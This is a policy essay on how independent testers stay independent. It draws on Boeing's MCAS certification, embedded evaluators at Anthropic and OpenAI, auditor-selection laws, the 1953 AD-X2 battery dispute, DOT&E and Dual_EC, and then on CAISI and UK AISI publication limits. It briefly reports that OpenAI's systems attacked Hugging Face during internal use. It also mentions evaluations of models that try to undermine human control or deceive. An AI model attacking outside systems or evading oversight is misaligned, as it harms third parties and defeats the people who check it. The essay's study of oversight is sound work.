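The new aircraft had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal part of the tail about four times as far in one activation. The revised software could do this based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

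Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the certification in 2019. They concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had told the agency about changes to the system in fragments, without presenting the system as a whole. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about how MCAS worked.

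In September 2020, investigators for the House transportation committee reported that at least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known about a 2012 simulator test in which a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA about the test. In the Cutter incident, too, a warning did not reach the people making the decision. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

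Inquiries disagreed about whether delegation was to blame. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and had helped make American aviation very safe. The FAA's acting head had told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do the work itself. The House investigators described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. More government inspectors would not have helped if their managers still sided with the company.

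Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's unit, and it assigns advisers whom members can contact directly. Managers who interfere with a member's work risk fines. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical systems. In 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate but did not eliminate them.

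The FAA also began to compare Boeing's work with its own. After the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in September 2025 it let the company resume in alternate weeks. If Boeing's inspectors pass aircraft that the FAA's would stop, the difference should appear in the faults each group records.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

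Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is inadequate because some of the worst risks arise when a developer uses a model internally, long before the public sees it. OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face during that earlier stage, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

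In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer admit a team of outside evaluators and give it the kind of access employees have. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

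METR had already started work at Anthropic. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there from August to October, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team was receiving employee-like access.

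In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already uses Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code more widely than any other customer. Anthropic pays for the evaluations directly, though it acknowledged in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither existed yet.

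Anthropic's published criteria say that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture appears to meet that standard, since $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of its revenue of roughly $70 billion. But a small share of revenue does not rule out dependence. Although the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned less than 1 percent of its revenue from the energy company Enron, the partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did. Andersen approved Enron's false accounts before both companies collapsed. It also earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. In response, Congress barred auditors in 2002 from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but no such rule applies to AI evaluators.

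OpenAI started later and gave less access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce. Their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

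Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the group's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, supplies the devices and must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which would help readers see where to be sceptical.

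Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The 737 MAX inquiries show why this matters, because the employees who knew about the simulator test also had the most to lose by mentioning it. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected these relationships to deepen.

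### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought considerable control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators work.

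Developers' fear of exposing their secrets is reasonable, but it is hard to protect those secrets without also hiding evidence about risk. To explain a conclusion, an evaluator may need to cite how much computing power a company used, how it trained a model and how fast its research is moving, all of which is commercially valuable information.

Under the agreements that followed, evaluators control their conclusions, but developers have some control over the evidence. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, though it can require METR to remove certain sensitive details (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research also cannot publish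 what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models that embedding was supposed to reach. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, was the first large test of such terms. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the cuts, and published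 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, but they did learn something that Anthropic had not told them. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report, which METR had read, gave a central estimate of just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR then disagreed with the company in print. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

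METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against the claim that METR is too close to the company to criticise it. SE Gyges bases that claim partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Such friendships would disqualify many financial auditors. One published disagreement does not show that METR would press a finding that could stop a release, but an evaluator afraid of Anthropic would be unlikely to choose this subject for a public disagreement.

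Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers have long given software companies such time, usually with a fixed limit such as 90 days. Without a limit, a developer could delay an awkward report until a newer model had made it irrelevant.

### Hired auditors and the new state laws

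On 29 September 2026, leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies will select and pay these auditors, as Anthropic did with Accenture.

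Several US states have passed laws on who may check AI systems, mostly concerning independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to test systems against set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency grant the title to organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but does not require developers to use one. Connecticut's pilot scheme, with up to five verifiers, gives companies an incentive to take part by letting those that pass use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit.

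Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law names no agency to decide who qualifies. Since the developer commissions the audit, it will presumably choose the auditor.

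Accountants check a company's books against standards that thousands of firms share, but AI auditors have no comparable standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and warns against talk of "auditing" before there are standards to audit against. Without such standards, auditors have to rely on judgement, and two competent firms could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. This makes the ability to choose an auditor more valuable to a developer.

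### Would licensed verifiers be lenient?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue for private verifiers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that compete to find the best way to achieve them. Developers must hire one of these firms, and the government revokes the licence of any firm that fails to deliver the outcomes.

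Such firms could move faster than a government department. They can pay market salaries, change a test without a public consultation, and hire people who would never go through civil service recruitment. Developers would bear the cost. If one firm's method proved bad, others would be using different ones, whereas a mistake at a single public laboratory affects every result it issues. States like California have no testing body of their own for frontier models, so without private verification they may realistically have no verification.

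The usual example of this risk is credit ratings before the financial crisis of 2008, when American banks paid rating agencies to grade bundles of mortgages. If one agency would not give the top grade, the bank could go to another. Investors trusted the grades partly because the American government had officially designated the agencies. When the housing market fell, many of the best-rated securities lost most of their value. A licence can therefore make a lenient tester more dangerous, because people trust its results more.

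In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government would catch lenient verifiers by checking outcomes. That could work for frequent harms such as fraud, because a bad verifier's clients would soon have worse records than a good one's. It could not work for a catastrophe that happens once, and most of the new laws are about catastrophes. Mortgage ratings had a similar weakness, because the rating agencies looked accurate as long as house prices rose.

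Few people are qualified for this work, and many of them share employers, friends and opinions with the staff of the frontier developers. Kalkar and colleagues fear that such verifiers would overlook the same things the developers do, even if the developers weren't paying them. They also recommend that verifiers not sell advice to the companies they check, a rule American law already applies to financial auditors in many cases. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license verifiers and would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection would encourage firms to enter a risky business, but it would also remove one of the few penalties for careless work.

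### Separating payment from choice

A government can make companies pay for testing without letting them choose the tester. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory levy on developers, larger for those whose models take more work to assess. One public or non-profit body would decide which verifiers were qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the levy, assign a verifier to each job and pay it. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original verifier could block its use. Kalkar and some of her co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might receive money from such a fund. But the design resembles one that economists have tested.

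In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59 percent did. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The new scheme assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

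*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to record a false pass. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from repeat measurements. Repeat measurements were possible because anyone with the right instrument can measure smoke. To repeat a test of an AI model, a second team would need access to the same version of the model and the same amount of computing power.

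A pool would also need more AI testers than exist now. Random assignment protects against favouritism when there are dozens of auditors, but a developer that faces only four or five can learn what each tends to look for. Security screening could also weaken random assignment. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to screen people who enter its offices, but if it could reject assigned teams without explanation, it could in effect choose its testers. Kalkar and colleagues would instead have the public body do the vetting, and would send disputes about access to an arbitrator whose decision binds the company.

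The greatest obstacle may be political. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment to have a public board assign rating agencies to new securities. Negotiators from the two houses replaced it with a requirement to study the idea. The Securities and Exchange Commission published its study in 2012 but never created the board, and issuers still choose who rates them. Kalkar and colleagues model their way of collecting the money on the levy that American companies pay for the oversight of their auditors, but those companies also choose their own auditors.

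Repeat checks need less legislation than a pool. CAISI and UK AISI could rerun a random sample of private evaluators' reported tests on the same model versions and publish how often the results agree. If evaluators didn't know which tests the government would repeat, they would have a reason to be careful with all of them, whoever pays them.

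## Political control and the right to publish

CAISI and UK AISI could check private evaluators' work in this way only if their governments let them publish what they found. Independence of publication means that testers can release results without a politician's permission. Independence of method means that they decide how to run a test and what the data mean, and independence of appointment means that the head of the body keeps the job when the results are unwelcome. A body can have one of these without the others, as a 1953 dispute over a powder for car batteries showed at the National Bureau of Standards (NBS).

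### Thirty years of battery additives

A lead-acid battery runs down as the material on its plates turns into lead sulfate, and charging reverses the change. If the battery is left discharged for a long time, the sulfate grows into larger, harder crystals and the battery becomes difficult to charge. Alternating slow charging with periods of discharge can often restore it. From about 1915, companies also sold chemicals that they said would help. Many were mixtures of Epsom salt (magnesium sulfate) and Glauber's salt (sodium sulfate).

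NBS began testing these additives in 1919 and never found one that worked, according to NIST's history of the affair. In 1931 it issued a pamphlet, Letter Circular 302, that dismissed additives as a class. The pamphlet named no brands because the Bureau's policy was not to endorse or condemn brands publicly. This lowered the risk of complaints from individual makers, but it also let every maker reply that its own product was different.

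Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator who ran a small company in Oakland, California, made that reply. In 1948 his consultant Merle Randall, a well-known retired chemist, wrote to the Bureau that the product later sold as AD-X2 contained the two familiar sulfates but behaved differently from a simple mixture of them. George Vinal, who led the Bureau's battery work, saw no reason to change the pamphlet, and the director, Edward Condon, turned down a senator's request for a test. In January 1949 Vinal tested AD-X2 anyway, on two batteries, for his own information. He found no benefit and told nobody outside the Bureau.

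Ritchie could therefore go on telling customers that the Bureau had condemned a product it had never tested. The National Better Business Bureau, a private association that campaigned against false advertising, wanted a statement to rebut him. In July 1950 Condon departed from usual practice and let the association announce that the Bureau of Standards had tested AD-X2 and found it no better than similar products. The association distributed 50,000 copies of the announcement. *Newsweek* and several trade magazines took Ritchie's side, and his sales rose sharply. After the Bureau of Standards published its full results in January 1951 as Circular 504, with the brands in code, his sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of that year to $40,000 in the last.

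### Controlled tests against testimonials

The Bureau had to show that AD-X2 did nothing, which no experiment can strictly prove. A test can only show that any benefit was too small to detect under the chosen conditions, and Ritchie could always propose other conditions. AI evaluators have the same difficulty when they report that a model lacks an ability.

Ritchie relied on satisfied customers. Garages, fleet owners and some military mechanics had put the powder into dead batteries, charged them as he instructed, and watched them recover. They had not given similar batteries the same treatment without the powder as a control. Ritchie's brochure claimed that the powder restored about 70 percent of discarded sulfated batteries. If slow charging alone revived seven batteries in ten, a mechanic who added powder to all ten would see the same seven recover and would credit the powder.

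In 1952 Allen Astin, who had succeeded Condon as director, agreed to a test based on Ritchie's procedure. The Bureau's staff added AD-X2 to half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's representatives then examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Astin had written to Ritchie before the test that he expected him to accept the outcome. Ritchie refused because the Bureau had changed his procedure. He objected most to the change in when to replace some of the acid with water. Astin thought they had agreed on a compromise, but neither side had put it in writing.

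The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also ran tests, at the request of a Ritchie supporter on the staff of the Senate's small business committee. In December 1952 the committee published a summary with comments by Keith Laidler, a chemist who had advised Ritchie. Laidler said the tests showed "beyond reasonable doubt" that AD-X2 was valuable. MIT's own report had reached no conclusion about the product's commercial value. Its team had worked with very dilute acid, of the kind found in an almost flat battery. When NBS repeated the work, it could confirm only one of eight reported effects. Treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging slowly, which made no difference to a car.

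### Astin's dismissal and return

In February 1953 the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders, marked "Fraudulent". By then the new president, Eisenhower, had appointed a businessman, Sinclair Weeks, as secretary of commerce, responsible for the Bureau. AD-X2's salesmen had apparently revived an old battery at a company on whose board Weeks sat. At Weeks's request, the postmaster general suspended the fraud order within days.

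On 4 March, Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, who had run a pen company, ordered the Bureau to stop giving out information about battery additives. A department official then told the Bureau to burn its copies of Circular 504 but settled for having them locked away. The Bureau's photographer copied the underlying data to preserve it. On 24 March, Sheaffer asked for Astin's resignation.

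A week later, Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau was not "sufficiently objective", because it ignored "the play of the market place". Many newspapers took this as a demand for politically convenient results. Scientific societies protested, and as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. The threat mattered beyond the battery dispute because the Bureau also did military work. According to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*, the military had supplied 80 percent of the Bureau's budget in fiscal 1952, during the Korean War. The head of the Bureau's weapons work warned that losing staff would set back the country's guided missile programme.

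Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused to organise the review unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks gave way on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect.

The committee questioned both sides for five days in June. Its chairman, Edward Thye, kept asking why hard-headed businessmen would reorder a useless product. Astin answered that a fleet owner who wanted to know whether AD-X2 worked should put it in half of his batteries and compare the halves. Harold Weber, who had led the MIT tests, told the senators that nobody could draw firm conclusions from those tests about the product's usefulness. The committee proposed no new law.

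Weeks reinstated Astin in August and later became a strong supporter of the Bureau. In October the Academy's reviewers judged the Bureau's battery testing "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit". At the reviewers' request, the Bureau had also put an additive into three of six cells in its own power supply. Ten and a half years later, the treated cells had 3.5 percent of the untreated cells' capacity. Three cells are a small sample, but the result does not favor the additive.

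Astin got his job back and the reviewers endorsed his methods, but the Bureau did not regain its freedom to publish as easily. In April 1953 the Commerce Department had ordered it to submit many new publications for advance approval. The copies of Circular 504 went into an attic, and NIST's historian found no sign that the department ever lifted the ban on distributing them.

A second committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, reviewed the whole Bureau. On its advice, the government moved the Bureau's weapons programmes and their 2,000 staff to the armed services, and scientific societies began inspecting each of the Bureau's divisions every year. The committee also wanted the secretary of commerce to share responsibility for the policy on product tests, so that scientists would not have to defend it alone. The Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products.

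Ritchie kept his business. In 1955 an examiner at the Federal Trade Commission ruled that his customers' testimony offset the scientific evidence, and the commission dropped its case the next year. Ritchie then advertised AD-X2 as government tested and approved, until the commission ordered him to stop in 1960.

### What the Bureau's critics had right

Weeks was wrong about AD-X2 but right that the Bureau had power over products it was supposed neither to approve nor to condemn. Its findings could lead to an advertising case or a fraud order that a small firm could not afford to fight. In reply to similar criticism, Astin said that the Bureau only found facts and left regulation to others. That was true, but it did not help a manufacturer who thought the findings were wrong. Ritchie had no formal way to challenge a test result at the Bureau, so he wrote to his distributors, who wrote to their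 senators. Twenty-eight senators contacted the Bureau in the second half of 1951.

The Bureau had also grown too close to one side. Vinal asked the Better Business Bureau whether to issue a new pamphlet, and Condon let it publish a brand name that the Bureau would not publish itself. After an angry meeting between Astin and Laidler, one of Astin's senior colleagues sent documents about the disagreement to the head of Laidler's university department. This was very likely an attempt to put pressure on a critic.

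Some of the early evidence was weak. The laboratory results in Circular 504 came from five used batteries, although the Army had separately tested 200 in vehicles. The Bureau had to repeat its first tests for the Federal Trade Commission because it had not used the samples the commission supplied. Later tests on 126 batteries removed most of these doubts, but the Bureau never ran its own field trial and never explained why customers were satisfied. NIST suggests that the instructions in the packet were good. A customer who had paid for the powder would follow them carefully, cleaning the battery and charging it slowly, and might never find out that the powder was unnecessary.

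An open test in 1949, on terms agreed in writing, would not have satisfied Ritchie, but it would have taken away his best argument. The Bureau did not comment on brands because it wanted to be fair to manufacturers, but its silence made it look as though it was hiding something.

### The law that protects DOT&E

Astin had no legal protection, because the president could dismiss the director of NBS at will. He kept his job because eminent scientists defended him and the missile programme needed his staff. In 1983, Congress wrote some protection into the law that created DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office.

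The president appoints the director from civilian life, "without regard to political affiliation and solely on the basis of fitness", and the Senate must confirm the choice. The president may dismiss the director at any time but must tell both houses of Congress why. These rules would not have saved Astin, but they would have prevented Weeks from removing him by privately demanding his resignation.

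The director can take a concern straight to the Secretary of Defense without clearing it with anyone else in the Pentagon. Each year the director also reports on the department's operational tests to the Secretary and Congress at the same time. The Secretary may add comments but cannot hold the report back until its conclusions are more favorable. If the report is classified, the director must also give Congress an unclassified version. The law entitles the director to see all the test data the office needs. It also bars the director from running developmental tests, which engineers use to improve a weapon, so that the office does not judge its own work.

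These rights have limits. The Pentagon had opposed the new office, and the office's first director did not start until April 1985, about eighteen months after the law passed. In January 2022 the office moved some details of weapons' faults from its public report to a restricted version for officials and Congress. The law also did not stop the defence secretary from cutting the office's staff in 2025. But members of Congress know when the report is due and notice if it is late or unusually short.

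### Dual_EC and the National Security Agency

A testing or standards body can also keep its director and its right to publish but lose the independence of its methods, if it relies on an expert agency whose work it cannot check. This happened to NIST with Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers that it included in a 2006 standard. Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys, and an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can read the encrypted messages.

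The National Security Agency (NSA) had proposed the method. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can add together. Multiplying a point by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The standard supplied two fixed points, P and Q. In each round the generator multiplies Q by a secret number *s* and outputs most of the result. It then multiplies P by *s* to get the secret for the next round.

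This is safe only if nobody knows how P and Q are related. Suppose whoever chose them knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person can observe one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the part the generator leaves out, and recover *s*Q. Multiplying by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which is the next secret. They can then predict every later number.

In 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where Q had come from. A contractor working on the standard replied that the NSA had rejected generating it in a way others could check, and that he could not discuss the matter publicly. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, demonstrated the possible back door at a conference. NIST kept Dual_EC in its standard and did not advise people to stop using it until September 2013, when newspapers reported on leaked documents in which the NSA described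 its influence over the standard. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA kept *d*, but the standard was untrustworthy because the NSA could choose the points.

Those who may have planted the weakness did not keep control of it. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall software. They had replaced its version of Q with their own so they could decrypt its customers' traffic.

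NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the successor to the committee that had defended Astin, to review what had gone wrong. The committee consulted seven outside experts, including the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, and reported in July 2014. NIST is required by law to consult the NSA on this work, and the committee did not recommend ending that consultation. It advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that its staff could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It also advised NIST to be open about what the NSA had contributed. NIST later promised to identify the NSA's contributions to its standards.

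The executive order of June 2026 gives the NSA more power over AI than it ever had over random number generators, because the agency's director decides which models cross the hacking threshold. The director must consult officials including the national cyber director and the head of the president's science office, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). But outsiders will not be able to examine a classified test, whereas Shumow and Ferguson were able to find the flaw in the Dual_EC random number generator because NIST had published the method.

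### CAISI's year

CAISI exists because of decisions by the Commerce Department, and its director has no protection like DOT&E's. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it, but he was out within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked somebody else while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. But the Washington Post, as summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, reported that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

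Either way, Burns did not lose the job over a test result, as Astin had. It is also fair to be concerned when someone will judge the models of a developer they used to work for. But a body that tests frontier models will find few experts who have never worked for a frontier developer, and a conflict-of-interest rule would be more convincing if officials applied it before appointing someone.

His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, left in July after about three months. Public accounts give no evidence that he left over a finding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, noted that he left while Washington was reconsidering how to oversee frontier models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, sworn in on 30 June, would also run CAISI for the time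 being, and that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent head within weeks. It had not named one by early November. A temporary head who already has a large laboratory to run is poorly placed to argue with the White House about publication.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. His office later asked American developers to keep new models from UK AISI. The White House fired Cairncross in November. Lim's *White House fires National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross* (2026) quotes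 a source who thought this would strengthen the White House's cybersecurity team. Nobody has announced whether CAISI may now publish again.

Despite the pause, CAISI published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and NIST later announced one of GLM-5.3. These reports included American models mainly for comparison. In late 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes had published joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a testing body publishes its findings about foreign products but withholds those about domestic ones, it may give the public a distorted picture even if every report is accurate.

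In August the Commerce Department also removed its scientific integrity policy's promise that findings would not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". The revision was unannounced, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The immediate controversy concerned the Census Bureau, but the policy applies to every agency in the department, including NIST and therefore CAISI. A separate federal rule still requires statistical agencies such as the Census Bureau to be impartial and free from undue influence, but it does not cover NIST, which is not a statistical agency.

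### Should the results be secret?

The official reason for CAISI's pause was that the government was setting up a new classified process, and public reports from another agency might have conflicted with it. That is a reasonable argument for a few weeks' delay. Agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House did not publish that either. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

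There are better reasons for keeping some results secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a type of network could show criminals which model to use and how to instruct it. Governments, like private evaluators, also have reason to protect developers' trade secrets and give them time to fix flaws. Developers who voluntarily lend their models for testing could stop if each test led to embarrassing publicity.

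Most of these reasons for secrecy apply only to certain details or for a limited time. A government can keep the tasks secret but publish the score, the number of attempts and the computing budget. It can delay publication until the model is on sale and the developer has had a set period to fix any faults. DOT&E already does something similar, giving classified findings to those who need them and publishing an unclassified report. Publishing even a single score may sometimes be dangerous, but an official who wants to withhold one could explain why to a congressional committee.

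At least one senator from the president's party has also objected to secrecy. Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June about the reported order. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, argued that more research by CAISI's experts would help American developers of models and benchmarks to compete, and cited the centre's public evaluation of DeepSeek. Companies could also use such results to choose models for their security teams, and other testers need to see a test before they can correct mistakes in it.

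Secrecy could also hurt the testing body itself, as the AD-X2 case suggests. NBS defended itself successfully because it had years of data that outside scientists could examine. If CAISI's findings were classified and it concluded that a popular American model was dangerous, the developer could call the test unfair and CAISI could not answer in public. Officials might also leak a convenient result and keep the rest classified, which would protect politicians more than the testers.

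### Closeness to the White House

In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They did not say which one. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Supporters argue that closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Closer ties could also save time, because a warning about a dangerous model might otherwise have to pass through several managers at NIST and the Commerce Department before reaching anyone able to act. In the Cutter incident, Bernice Eddy's warning about live polio virus got no further than her superior.

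Critics worry that political officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration was hard to trust as an overseer of AI because it had cut agencies and was open to outside interests. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI result. But the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models in June (The Daily Signal, *SCOOP*, 2026). Officials who have restricted a product, or who want to promote it abroad, have a stake in the test results.

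Informal arrangements are a bigger problem than closeness to power, because they may leave no record of what officials asked for or what the testers changed. DOT&E's director reports to the Secretary of Defense, but that reporting line is in the law and Congress receives the same report as the Secretary. Sheaffer at least put his order to NBS in writing, so senators and historians could find out who had given it.

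### UK AISI inside a ministry

UK AISI has no founding law either. Its staff are civil servants, and ministers are responsible for what it publishes. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the government would turn it into an arm's-length body, which is publicly funded but has more freedom from ministers. Instead, the reorganisation of July 2026 moved it to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister. The government had already made the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, the prime minister's adviser on AI in 2025.

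In practice UK AISI has published far more than CAISI about American models. It published success rates for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and an account of its own mistakes in the hacking tests of July 2026. Most British civil servants must by law be appointed on merit and follow a code of impartiality, so an incoming minister cannot normally replace the head of a technical unit with a political ally.

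British ministers have had less reason to interfere, however. The models that UK AISI tests are mostly American, so an unfavourable report usually embarrasses a foreign company. The British government has no leading AI developer of its own to protect, though it wants American developers to invest in the country and keep sharing their models, which could make it cautious. Ministers would have more reason to interfere with what UK AISI publishes if a British company built a leading model, or if a minister had just signed a large contract for a model that the institute then found unsafe.

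Britain has already dealt with a similar problem in official statistics. A 2007 law created the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament instead of a minister. Statisticians announce publication dates in advance, so a minister cannot delay bad unemployment figures without people noticing. UK AISI could not set its dates that far ahead, because developers decide when to release their models. But it could commit to publishing a summary within, say, thirty days of each release, and to saying publicly when it had tested a model but could not publish the result.

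## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

A testing body needs staff who can produce useful findings, as well as the freedom to publish them. UK AISI and CAISI recruit from a small group of researchers, whom developers can pay many times what the two bodies can. Both bodies also lost senior staff in 2026.

### What leaves with a tester

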